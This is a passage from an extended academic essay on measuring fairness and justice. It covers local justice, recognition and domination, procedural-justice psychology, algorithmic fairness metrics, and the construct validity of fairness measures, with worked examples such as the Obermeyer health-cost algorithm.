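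The official criterion may differ from the one that decides the outcome. Many firms say they lay off the least able workers first and use seniority only to break ties. But their measures of ability are so crude that most workers tie, so in practice seniority decides who is laid off. Someone checking such a firm for fairness would learn little from its written policy.

People also adapt to the rules. Roth's (1993) review of Elster's *Local Justice* describes how American doctors began putting fetuses on the transplant waiting list so they would build up waiting time. Most patients get sicker during a long wait, but many fetuses with organ defects aren't harmed by the defects until birth separates them from the mother's circulation. Waiting time therefore stopped being a partial measure of need once doctors could build it up before the need arose. Roth suggests that understanding what rules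 were for may require studying how they have changed. He also notes that Elster's wide range of cases produced no concise set of organising principles.

Elster's work describes and explains local practices but doesn't show that they are fair, and his account of seniority is a good reason not to assume so. If workers expect their firm never to dismiss more than 49% of them, the most senior 51% can vote for seniority out of pure self-interest. Where women and members of minorities entered the workforce more recently, they are dismissed first. American courts used to strike down some seniority rules for this reason, but later required proof that the employer had adopted the rule to discriminate. A majority of the people concerned may thus agree on a rule because the burdens fall on everyone else. Job applicants get no vote because they don't work at the firm yet.

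Elster himself doesn't defer to local custom. He proposes that firms lay off their newest workers last, because regular work does the most good for the young, and he admits that unions would fiercely oppose this. As a compromise, he suggests a lottery in which a worker's chance of staying is proportional to the square root of their years of service. Someone with two years would have a little under half the chance of someone with ten. He got the idea of weighted lotteries from Dutch medical schools, which used them to admit students with middling grades, so a principle used in one setting can at least be suggested for another.

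### What a list of shares leaves out

Walzer and Elster both ask who should get what. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought this question leaves out much of what people mean by injustice. *Five Faces of Oppression* (Young, 2014), first published in 1988, describes injustice as oppression and domination. These include unfair shares, but also matters that aren't about distribution, such as how people make decisions, how they divide up work, and whose culture counts as normal.

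In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young gives the example of an Ohio city where a major employer announces it is closing its plant. The residents are angry about losing their jobs, but they also object that a few executives could put half the city out of work without consulting anyone. Generous compensation would not resolve that complaint. Similarly, the firm with the ranking program might hire equal shares of every group and still have some jobs that involve giving orders and others that involve taking them. Measuring hiring means taking those jobs as given, whereas Young asks who designed them and whether the people who do them had any say.

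The philosopher Nancy Fraser worried that this kind of criticism could go too far and obscure economic inequality. In *Justice Interruptus*, Fraser (1997) proposes to defend only those claims about identity and difference that people can coherently combine with social equality. She treats redistribution and recognition as separate demands. Her best-known illustration is a wealthy Black banker on Wall Street who can't get a taxi to stop for him, a problem that more money wouldn't solve. She later added representation, which concerns who gets a voice in political decisions and who counts as a member of the community.

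The demands can conflict. A benefit that goes only to the poor may raise their incomes while marking them as people who can't look after themselves. Elizabeth Anderson, whose criticism of luck egalitarianism rests on the idea that people should stand as equals, made a similar point in 1999. She imagined a "State Equality Board" that sends cheques to disabled, untalented and unattractive people, with letters explaining that the money makes up for their inferior lives. Even if the cheques were exactly the right size, the letters would be insulting, and nobody could detect the insult from the recipients' finances.

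These arguments show that a fair distribution isn't enough for justice, but domination and lack of recognition may still be measurable. Researchers could send Black and white testers in similar suits to hail taxis on the same corner and count how many drivers stop for each group. The counts would be quite a good indicator of recognition.

Domination is harder to measure because it concerns what powerful people could do as well as what they do. Suppose a manager may dismiss anyone without giving a reason but has never done so. His workers still have to please him, but an indicator based on events, such as recorded dismissals, would miss this. An indicator based on his powers might detect it. For example, an auditor could read the contracts to check whether he must give reasons and whether workers can appeal to somebody else.

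Interpreting such indicators would still require a theory. Surgeons have power over patients and teachers over pupils, and most people don't think all of this power is unjust. Young, Fraser and Anderson help more with finding neglected complaints than with deciding how much weight each deserves. Fraser does offer a test: whether social arrangements let people take part in social life as peers. This rules out, for instance, a group's demand to be recognized as superior. But two people who accept the test can disagree about whether a particular arrangement passes.

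Criticism of the standard measures on grounds of injustice can also lead to new measures. In *Measuring Fairness in an Unfair World*, Herington (2020) argues that the most popular parity measures rest on idealised assumptions that fail where there is historical injustice or continuing oppression. Herington proposes an alternative framework for measurement called distributive fairness. Young would presumably agree more with the criticism than with the term "distributive fairness".

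### Putting the setting into the software

Kuppler and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, try to make room for local principles by splitting automated decisions into two steps. A program first predicts something about each person, such as how ill they will become. An institution then uses a rule to decide who gets the good being distributed. They reserve "fairness" for the prediction and "justice" for the rule. They take the idea of local justice from Elster and offer four principles on which the rule might be based: equality, desert, need and efficiency.

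In one of their examples, an institution has two units of a good for three candidates. Suppose the candidates are patients and the numbers are health scores. (The starting scores below are ones that reproduce the paper's results.)

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health now | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Gain if treated | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Health if A and B get treatment | 4 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
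| Health if A and C get treatment | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Health if B and C get treatment | 2 | 7 | 5 | 14 |

Treating B and C is the most efficient choice because it gives the highest total. Treating A and C would make outcomes most equal, and would also meet the greatest need, since they are the sickest. Equal treatment would require a lottery, which could select any pair, and desert can't be judged without information about what the patients have done. Even if the predictions were perfectly accurate, the hospital would still have to choose between A and B.

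This shows clearly that accuracy alone doesn't make a decision just. Kuppler and colleagues give the hospital a useful list of options, but they don't say which principle suits which good. They ask the institution to find one that it can defend to every candidate, and they acknowledge, following Elster, that in practice the choice results from bargaining.

They propose a standard for predictions called error fairness, which requires that errors be unrelated to any feature of the candidates, including unprotected ones such as left-handedness. They reason that a public agency may be the only source of a good, so any group that its program persistently misjudges cannot get that good elsewhere. Since nobody can observe every feature, they call the standard an aspiration. They suggest testing it by using the features on record to predict the program's errors and calculating R², the share of the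 variation in errors that those features explain, which should ideally be zero.

The test is weaker than the standard. Suppose the lender from the earlier example has 100 applicants in each group, and group membership is the only feature on record. The program gives everyone in group A a 60% chance of repaying and everyone in group B a 30% chance. If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, the errors in A are −0.4 for the 60 people who repay and 0.6 for the 40 who default. In B they are −0.7 for 30 people and 0.3 for 70. The errors average zero in both groups, so R² is zero. Yet the errors depend on the group, since the program underestimates borrowers who would repay by much more in B than in A. If the lender has money for 100 loans and ranks applicants by score, all the loans go to group A.

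Kuppler and colleagues mention another statistic, mutual information, that would detect the difference. They could also reply that the lopsided result should be addressed in the decision rule. That is fair, but it makes their claim that fairness and justice never conflict seem too optimistic. The harm an error does depends on the rule that uses the prediction, so engineers can't decide which errors matter most without knowing the rule.

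Wielinga, in *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, comes closer to a verdict by starting from Walzer. He asks which goods a system distributes, what the proper criterion is for distributing each, and which spheres the distributor and the recipients belong to. For a system already in use, he also asks which criterion it actually applies. He leaves open how to find the proper criterion, so his method doesn't depend on Walzer's claim that shared meanings supply it.

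Wielinga's example is a program that flags people on unemployment benefits for fraud inspections, and may flag those without a university education more often. The good at stake is social security, which Wielinga assumes should be distributed according to need. Wrongly withholding something that a person needs is a serious harm, so the agency should above all avoid flagging honest claimants. He concludes that the most suitable of the standard measures is an equal false positive rate in each group.

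Wielinga's reasoning is attractive because he argues from the nature of the good to a particular measure, but it doesn't fully support the measure he chooses. An equal error rate, like any parity requirement, would let the program flag 40% of honest claimants, as long as it did so in both groups. Need is a more direct reason for a low rate in every group, such as "no more than 2%", than for an equal one. Wielinga partly recognises this, since he says that need calls for minimising such errors regardless of group and describes the equal rate as an approximation.

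The argument also depends on what the agency does after the program flags someone. If it stops payments during an inspection, a mistake may leave that person unable to pay rent. If it keeps paying and only asks for another document, the person loses an afternoon and perhaps feels humiliated. Wielinga points out that the same program may distribute suspicion and emotional harm along with money. None of this appears in the program's output, so an engineer would have to learn it from the people who run the office.

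Wielinga acknowledges a larger gap in Walzer's theory. It works well for cases where money or education gets people something it shouldn't, but race, gender and disability aren't goods that people distribute. A benefits program that favours men is still unfair under the theory, because being a man isn't a form of need. But a program that favoured people with even-numbered birthdays would be unfair for the same reason, and Wielinga accepts that a theory of fairness should give discrimination a more central place than this.

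## Can the fairness of a procedure be measured?

When an agency singles out a woman's benefits claim for inspection, she may care less about the result than about how the agency reached it. Perhaps nobody asked for her side, or her file contained someone else's earnings. As Rawls's account of gambling implies, outcomes alone can't reveal such faults, so anyone measuring procedural justice has to examine the procedure itself. Psychologists have mostly asked people how fair a procedure seemed, while computer scientists have tried to calculate a score from the model that makes the decision.

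### Trials in the laboratory

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began the psychological research on procedural fairness with *Procedural Justice* (1975), a book of experiments about trials. They compared adversary procedures, in which each side's lawyer presents its case, with inquisitorial ones, in which a neutral official gathers the evidence. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun 2005) explains that Thibaut and Walker classified procedures by who has process control, which is influence over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, and who has decision control, which is influence over the result.

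| Procedure | Who has process control | Who has decision control |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The disputants | The disputants |
| Mediation | The disputants and a third party | The disputants |
| Adversary trial | The disputants | A third party |
| Inquisitorial trial | A third party | A third party |

Diamond and Zeisel's *Book Review* (1977) describes the main experiments in the book. In one, participants faced a charge of business espionage. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. Each participant went through an adversary or an inquisitorial trial that ended in conviction or acquittal. Participants and observers both preferred the adversary trial. So did students in the United States, England, France and Germany when choosing among four procedures. In a test inspired by Rawls's veil of ignorance, people who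 didn't yet know which side they would be on made the same choice as people who did.

A later experiment in this tradition, *Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts* (1980), put 111 male undergraduates on trial for something they knew they hadn't done. They judged the verdict fairer and more accurate after an adversary trial. But since all of them were innocent, the accuracy of a given verdict didn't depend on the kind of trial. The procedure changed how accurate the verdict seemed, which is a reason not to use people's impressions of accuracy to measure it.

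Thibaut and Walker also tested how well the procedures worked. They first prejudiced half of the decision-makers with a series of cases in which similar conduct had usually been unlawful. They then gave all the decision-makers 50 facts about a case, 25 favouring each side. The prejudice affected verdicts more when one person presented all the facts than when two opponents presented half each. But MacCoun reports that when the parties' own representatives gathered the evidence, the decision-maker heard a more lopsided selection of the available facts. The adversary procedure was therefore better at resisting prejudice but worse at conveying the evidence. Experiments can measure both effects, but they can't determine how to weigh one against the other.

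Diamond and Zeisel doubted that students could stand in for the public. They also thought the experiments had exaggerated the difference between the two systems. In a real European court, the judge does most of the questioning, but opposing lawyers suggest evidence and may ask questions of their own. This is a serious objection to the claim that English and American courts are fairer than French and German ones, but a much weaker one to the finding that people want to present their own case.

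Evidence from outside the laboratory supports that finding. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration, where hearings were simple and the results weren't binding. Officials expected to save time, but cases took longer because people who would have settled privately now went to a hearing. According to MacCoun, private settlements fell from 92% of cases to 45%. In surveys, plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side as more important than winning or saving money.

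### Six rules and a questionnaire

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal extended the subject from trials to any procedure for sharing out benefits and burdens. He proposed six rules, which a benefits office could follow or break in these ways:

- Consistency: the office handles similar claims alike, whoever makes them and whenever they arrive.
- Suppression of bias: officials have no personal stake in a claim and don't prejudge it.
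- Accuracy: decisions rest on correct information.
- Correctability: somebody can change a wrong decision.
- Representation: the procedure takes account of the concerns of the people it affects.
- Ethicality: the office respects ordinary moral standards, for instance by not tricking claimants into confessions.

According to *Organizational Justice*, Leventhal argued that people would *view* a procedure as fair if it followed such rules. This is a prediction about opinion, but an auditor can check some of the rules without asking anyone's opinion, for example by giving the same file to ten officials and counting how many reach the same decision.

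In 2001 the organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt published a questionnaire that made perceived justice a standard variable in research on workplaces. It has separate scales for the fairness of outcomes, the fairness of procedures, respectful treatment and adequate explanation. The procedural scale has seven questions. Two are about Thibaut and Walker's process control and decision control, and the other five are about Leventhal's rules, except representation. People answer each question with a number from 1 to 5, and researchers average the answers. They can then test whether firms with higher averages have fewer resignations, for example.

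The average can hide the most important answers. Suppose an employee gives five questions the top mark of 5, and gives the bottom mark of 1 to the two about influencing the decision and appealing against it. Her average is 27 ÷ 7, or 3.9, even though she has no way to change a decision about her. A colleague with no particular complaint, who gives six questions a 4 and the seventh a 3, has the same average.

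People's views of a procedure also tend to match their views of its outcome. MacCoun cites a review of many studies that found a correlation of 0.64 between the two, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. Someone who likes a result may therefore rate the procedure more highly than it deserves.

### Accepting an authority's decision

The psychologist Tom Tyler applied these ideas to the police and the courts. He argued that people obey the law largely because they consider the authorities legitimate, and that this legitimacy depends largely on how the authorities treat people. For one study, he interviewed the same Chicago residents twice. Their opinion of the police and courts at the first interview predicted how far they complied with the law by the second. Earlier compliance predicted later opinion less strongly.

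Tyler and the psychologist Yuen Huo later surveyed Californians who had dealt with police or courts. MacCoun gives their results as standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.46 means that people one standard deviation higher in trust were 0.46 standard deviations higher in acceptance, with the other factors held equal.

| | Acceptance of the decision | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the authority's motives | 0.46 | 0.12 |
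| Fair treatment | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Fairness of the outcome | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The first column strongly supports Tyler's view that treatment matters more than results. In the second column, none of the factors matters much. Tyler and Huo explained this by pointing out that fear of punishment can also make people comply.

Thibaut and Walker had supposed that people want a say because it helps them get a better result. Tyler and his colleague Allan Lind thought that respectful treatment also shows people that they are valued members of a group. This would explain why politeness matters even to people who lose. It may matter most to them. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) examined 45 studies and found that fair procedures typically had a larger effect when the outcome was bad.

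People's judgments of fairness and legitimacy depend on more than procedure. In one study that MacCoun describes, people who had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence thought a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* reports an experiment that varied both how justly a police department treated people and whether participants morally agreed with what those people had done. Just treatment raised the department's average legitimacy rating from 3.57 to 4.29. Agreement with the punished acts had a larger effect, lowering the rating from 4.50 to 3.36.

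### Does better treatment change behaviour?

Most of this evidence consists of correlations, so it is hard to tell cause from effect. The political scientist James Gibson argued that respect for an institution leads people to judge its procedures fair. In a national survey he found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy, 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance of decisions, and only 0.05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and a colleague replied that these numbers fit Tyler's theory. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the last correlation should be 0.42 × 0.15, or about 0.06. But the predicted correlation is the same if legitimacy causes both perceived fairness and acceptance, as Gibson thought, so the result doesn't settle the argument.

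In a broader criticism in 2017, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accepted that people who feel justly treated tend to respect the police and obey the law, but argued that no one had shown that changing police behaviour would affect people's respect or obedience. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed newer studies and reached much the same conclusion about crime, though they found encouraging evidence that training affects officers' attitudes. They argue that a lifetime of family, community and historical influences shapes what people think of the police, so one polite traffic stop is unlikely to change much. They insist that their objection goes beyond the lack of randomised experiments. Tyler replied to the 2017 essay that experiments in other fields already justified reform, according to the summary in *Recent Publications on Procedural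 Fairness* (2017).

Experiments with described or staged encounters show an immediate effect. In *‘I can see that it's bad for them’*, participants who saw police behave justly rated their legitimacy 3.28, compared with 2.80 among those who saw them behave unjustly. But these results don't show whether a neighbourhood's opinion will change.

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested such training on 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They paired 28 officers by background and randomly chose one of each pair for 40 hours of training in giving people a voice, staying neutral, treating people with respect and showing trustworthy motives. They also randomly chose which streets the trained officers would patrol over nine months. Observers who didn't know which officers had been trained accompanied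 officers on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions with the public.

The trained officers scored 27.8 on average for procedural justice and the others 23.8. The trained officers were disrespectful much less often and made over 60% fewer arrests. Recorded crime on their streets was 14% lower relative to the comparison streets, although residents' calls to the police about crime did not differ significantly. Residents' ratings of the police for procedural justice and legitimacy hardly changed on either set of streets, but residents of the trained officers' streets became less likely than the others to say that police harassed people or used too much force.

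This is the best evidence here about real policing, and it supports part of each side's case. Training improved conduct and may have reduced crime, as Tyler would hope. But any reduction in crime apparently didn't come from greater legitimacy, the mechanism his theory describes. Weisburd and colleagues suggest that untrained officers may have diluted the effect, since they still did about half the policing on these streets.

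The trial also shows that researchers can measure a procedure without relying on the opinions of the people subject to it. Using a checklist, the observers recorded an improvement that did not appear in the residents' ratings of procedural justice. Anyone who had used only those ratings would have concluded that the training failed.

### Courtesy and the right to decide

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a procedure is fair because people are satisfied with it. MacCoun tells of an American judge who held a settlement conference where the lawyers agreed on terms without their clients. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that she might refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement. On a questionnaire, she might well have given the procedure top marks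 for letting her express her views, although the lawyers had agreed on the terms before she spoke.

Her acceptance gave the settlement descriptive legitimacy, which is people's belief that an authority has the right to decide. Normative legitimacy is actually having that right. Definitions in the research often blur the two. *Police legitimacy and procedural justice for children and youth* quotes one that mentions only the belief that authorities are proper and just, and another that also requires power to conform to established rules. A survey can establish whether people hold the belief, but researchers have to examine what an authority does to find out whether it follows its rules. Deciding whether the rules deserve obedience requires moral argument.

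Tyler is clear that his theory doesn't address whether people ought to defer to the authorities. Others have been less careful. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun how to make meetings with customers more formal so that fewer of them would contest their claims. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* argues that any tactics that research identifies for winning compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as a test of whether they work. That must be right, because a tactic that made people accept fair decisions would probably also make them accept unfair ones.

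Some scholars describe contentment with an unjust system as "false consciousness". Many others dislike the term because it implies that professors understand people's lives better than the people themselves do. MacCoun proposes a more modest check, comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it works. Suppose 80 of 100 claimants say that their statement influenced the official, but the agency's records show that officials made every decision before reading the statements. Those 80 claimants are factually mistaken, so their high ratings are poor evidence that the procedure is fair, whatever justice requires.

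The timing of the question also affects the answer. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that before a decision, people prefer the procedure that seems likely to get them the best result, but afterwards they judge the procedure by how well they were treated. An agency could therefore get different scores for the same procedure by changing when it surveys people.

### Voting on the inputs

People can object to the information a program uses to score defendants, though they can't rate the program on its politeness. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues measure such objections by asking people whether it is fair to use each of a model's input features, such as age or previous convictions. The model's fairness score is the share of people who accept every feature it uses. If 90 of 100 people accept the first feature, 80 accept the second and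 72 accept both, a model that uses both scores 0.72.

The overlap must be counted from the individual answers, because totals of 90 and 80 acceptances allow any overlap from 70 to 80. Adding a feature can never raise the score. If a model uses ten features, each accepted by 95% of people, and the objections are unrelated to one another, it scores about 0.60. A program that refuses everyone or decides by coin toss uses no features, so it scores 1, the maximum.

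Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, set out two variants that take consequences into account. The first also counts people who accept a feature only if it makes predictions more accurate, provided that it does. To test this, the engineer compares the model's accuracy with and without the feature. If 80 people accept the use of age unconditionally and another 8 accept it only if it improves accuracy, all 88 count as accepting it when accuracy falls without it. If a feature widens the gap between groups, the second variant counts only the people who would still accept it.

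Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried these measures on two datasets and found that choosing features people accept reduced the fairness of outcomes only slightly but made the models somewhat less accurate. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues found that people disagreed considerably about which features are fair to use in predicting crime.

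The score is a form of descriptive legitimacy, so it depends on whom the researchers ask. If a survey of 100 people includes ten who have been defendants, and only those ten object to using a father's criminal record, the feature scores 0.90. A survey of defendants alone could give it zero. Bian and You add that respondents may be prejudiced and may change their minds. Still, the survey provides information that error rates don't, and an engineer who learned that most people object to a feature would have good reason to reconsider it.

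### Comparing explanations

The survey measure ignores what the model does with its features. A model might be given a person's race and barely use it, or use an innocent-looking feature as a substitute for race. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, therefore try to measure the model's reasoning. Their principle is that similar people from different groups should go through a similar decision process. They test it in three steps:

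1. They pick 50 people at random from each group and match each with the most similar person in the other group, which gives 100 pairs.
2. For every person, an established method called SHAP estimates how much each feature pushed the prediction up or down. These numbers serve as an explanation of the decision.
3. They measure the difference between the two groups' explanations, then repeatedly shuffle the explanations between the groups. The score is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

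Wang and colleagues call a model procedurally unfair if it scores 0.05 or less, which means that chance would rarely produce a difference this large. For each of nine datasets, they built one model to be fair and another to be unfair. The unfair models all scored 0.012 or less, and eight of the nine fair ones scored above 0.9.

An ordinary model trained on the COMPAS data about American defendants scored 0.619, although it predicted reoffending at rates that differed by 24 percentage points between Black defendants and others. Wang and colleagues conclude that its process was relatively unbiased even though its results were unequal. They also treat the model as a counterexample to the survey measure, because race was one of its inputs but did not clearly favour either group.

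The score is a p-value, so 0.619 does not mean that a model is 62% fair. A high score means only that the test found no difference, and a small test can miss a real one. In Wang and colleagues' trials, the test became better at exposing the unfair models as they increased the number of pairs. An organisation that wanted a good score could therefore use fewer pairs. Small datasets can also cause false alarms. The remaining fair model scored only 0.525 on German credit data, where the 200 people available included few close matches. When the researchers searched for matches among all 1,000 people in the dataset, its score rose to 0.708.

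A deeper difficulty is that the measure assumes one view of fair treatment. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, varied the weight that simple models gave to a sensitive attribute such as sex. With a weight of zero, the models scored at or near 1, but their approval rates still differed between groups because the data were biased. When the researchers made a model favour the disadvantaged group to offset that bias, its score fell, just as it did when the model favoured the advantaged group. People who think fair procedures must ignore group membership will welcome this result, but those who think procedures should correct for past injustice will consider the measure mistaken, and refining the statistics will not resolve their disagreement.

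Leventhal's rules help to show how much of a procedure each measure covers.

| Rule | Share of people who accept the features | Comparison of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Not covered | Partly: similar people in two groups, at one time |
| Suppression of bias | Only if respondents reject the features that cause it | Partly: different reasoning for the two groups, but not the designers' interests |
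| Accuracy | One variant covers the model's accuracy, but not errors in a person's file | Not covered |
| Correctability | Not covered | Not covered |
| Representation | Partly: people judge the features, but not the model's purpose | Not covered |
| Ethicality | Partly: respondents' moral views of the features | Only the principle of treating similar people alike |

Suppose a benefits program works from a file that wrongly lists a second job. If everybody agrees that earnings are fair to consider, and the program weighs them identically for men and women, it could get excellent scores on both measures and still stop payments to someone entitled to them. An auditor would learn more about the program's accuracy, in Leventhal's sense, by comparing a few hundred files with the claimants' payslips.

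## When does a number validly stand for a contested idea such as fairness?

Social scientists use the word "construct" for an idea that can't be observed directly, such as how well a teacher teaches or how fair a lender is. To measure a construct, they choose something they can observe, such as pupils' test scores, and a rule for turning it into a number. That rule is the construct's operational definition. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting number captures the idea.

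In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach recommend this framework to computer scientists, who they think often confuse an idea with its operational definition. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to the use of language models as judges.

A good measure should be reliable, which means it gives similar results as long as the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom a program rated from his pupils' test scores. He got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

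A reliable measure can still be wrong, so "Measurement and Fairness" describes seven kinds of validity to check. It applies them to income as a measure of socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position compared with other people's.

| Validity | Question | Income as a measure of socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes: a chief executive scores higher than a barista |
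| Content | Does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | No: it leaves out wealth, education and occupation |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the idea? | Partly: fuller measures also include income |
| Discriminant | Does it track a different idea by mistake? | It would if, for example, it matched gender perfectly |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't use? | Partly: income is a rough guide to what people buy |
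| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already believe about the idea? | Mostly: people with low incomes tend to be less healthy, but students from rich families are an exception |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Errors can do harm: a British benefits system could count two monthly wages as one month's income and pay people too little |

Validity is a matter of degree, and passing one check, such as agreement with similar measures, may prove little. COMPAS scores probably agree with those of other programs that use arrests to stand for crimes, but all these programs would miss crimes that led to no arrest.

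### Predicting costs instead of needs

Health systems in the US run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so many systems use software to find the patients who need care most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, where the software automatically picked out the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

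The algorithm didn't use race. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, and the hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. They suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

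Cost lacked content validity as a measure of need because it also depends on access to care. The researchers found this fault when they checked predictive validity by comparing the scores with patients' actual health.

Testing the algorithm more carefully against costs would not have revealed the problem. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but care for one costs $9,000 a year and care for the other, who has trouble getting to a clinic, costs $7,200. An algorithm that predicted both costs perfectly would have zero measured error but would still rank the second patient lower.

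Comparing selection rates would have been misleading. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a warning sign that only 18% of the selected patients were Black. But Black patients made up 12% of the sample, so the algorithm selected roughly 4.5% of them and 2.8% of white patients. Someone who looked only at these rates might have concluded that it favoured Black patients. To see that the rates looked unfair to Black patients, one would also need to know how ill the patients were.

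The study's most famous result, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They never brought in a sicker white patient from below the cutoff, so 46.5% is not the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) present it in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*.

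Obermeyer and colleagues tested new targets by training three algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
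| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share, a large effect, though smaller than the famous figure suggests. Even this target may understate the problem, because the researchers counted illnesses from diagnoses in medical records, and people who see doctors less often are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses.

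### One word, several ideas

Doctors largely agree about what it means to have diabetes, so the researchers had something to check the scores against. There may be no comparable standard for fairness, which is an "essentially contested" concept, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's 1956 term for ideas whose proper use people endlessly dispute. Rawls made a related distinction between the concept of justice, which people share, and their rival conceptions of it.

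On this view, whoever designs a fairness measure has to adopt one conception of fairness, and anyone who holds another can deny that the number measures fairness. Jacobs and Wallach interpret the COMPAS dispute this way, as a disagreement about values between ProPublica and the program's developer that better statistics could not have settled.

But the same reasoning would rule out measuring poverty. The European Union's statisticians count people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the national median, while the World Bank counts people who live on less than a fixed amount a day. If every income in a poor country doubled and prices stayed the same, poverty would fall under the Bank's definition but stay the same under the European one. Both figures are useful to readers who know which definition each one uses. Researchers who study well-being likewise distinguish how satisfied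 people are with their lives from how cheerful they felt yesterday.

Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to state which conception of fairness they are measuring, but don't require everyone to agree on it first. The formula for the Atkinson index requires analysts to state part of their conception by choosing a value for aversion to inequality.

The comparison with poverty is limited because a statistician can publish two poverty rates, but a lender with money for 90 loans must choose one set of borrowers. Choosing a conception of fairness may therefore decide who gets a loan. Jacobs and Wallach worry that people present this choice as a mathematical one, which makes it harder for those affected to take part in making it.

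Disagreement about fairness doesn't prove that every conception of it is mistaken, so someone who is sure of one could still hold that being fair means scoring well on the measure that matches it. But they can't use the score to persuade someone who rejects their conception, because treating the score as evidence of fairness assumes that the conception is right. Gallie's argument shows only this, so we can still measure how well a system satisfies a stated conception, and some results matter under several conceptions. Someone who wants the sickest patients to get extra care and someone who wants equally sick patients to have equal chances would both object to ranking patients by cost.

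### Can similarity between people be a distance?

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues proposed in 2012 that fairness means treating similar people similarly. This approach, called individual fairness, has a precise formula, which Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, explains and criticises:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

The formula D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) limits how differently a system M can treat two people, x and y. Here d(x, y) is how much they differ in ways that matter for the decision, Mx and My are the chances of each outcome that the system gives them, and D is the difference between those chances. Suppose two university applicants have nearly the same grades and test scores, so that d is 0.01. If the system gives one a 90% chance of admission and the other a 70% chance, D is 0.2, which is greater than d, so the system is unfair by this formula.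 Some parity measures allow a system to choose carefully from one group and at random from another, but this formula forbids it.

Fleisher argues, however, that defining d requires a prior judgment about what is fair. One university might count a Black applicant with a score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, because it thinks that the test is biased and that Black applicants have less access to test preparation. Another might favour white applicants because racism on its campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Each could satisfy the formula by choosing a suitable d, so the formula can't show which of them is fair.

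Some researchers would ask a panel of people to judge who is similar. Averaging the panel's answers won't remove a prejudice that all its members share. Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, reply that adding judges from different backgrounds may remedy this, in the hope that their biases differ. That would help with prejudices that only some people have, but not with those common throughout a society.

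Fleisher's most ambitious argument is that some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. He relies on a small-improvement test. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the admission test. Bridget has volunteered for charity, Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should make Claire the better applicant. But the committee could reasonably remain undecided, which suggests that neither applicant was better and that they weren't equal.

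Fleisher then imagines an ideal applicant, Alice, and argues that no consistent set of distances from her exists:

1. The committee can't decide between Bridget and Claire, so they are equally far from Alice.
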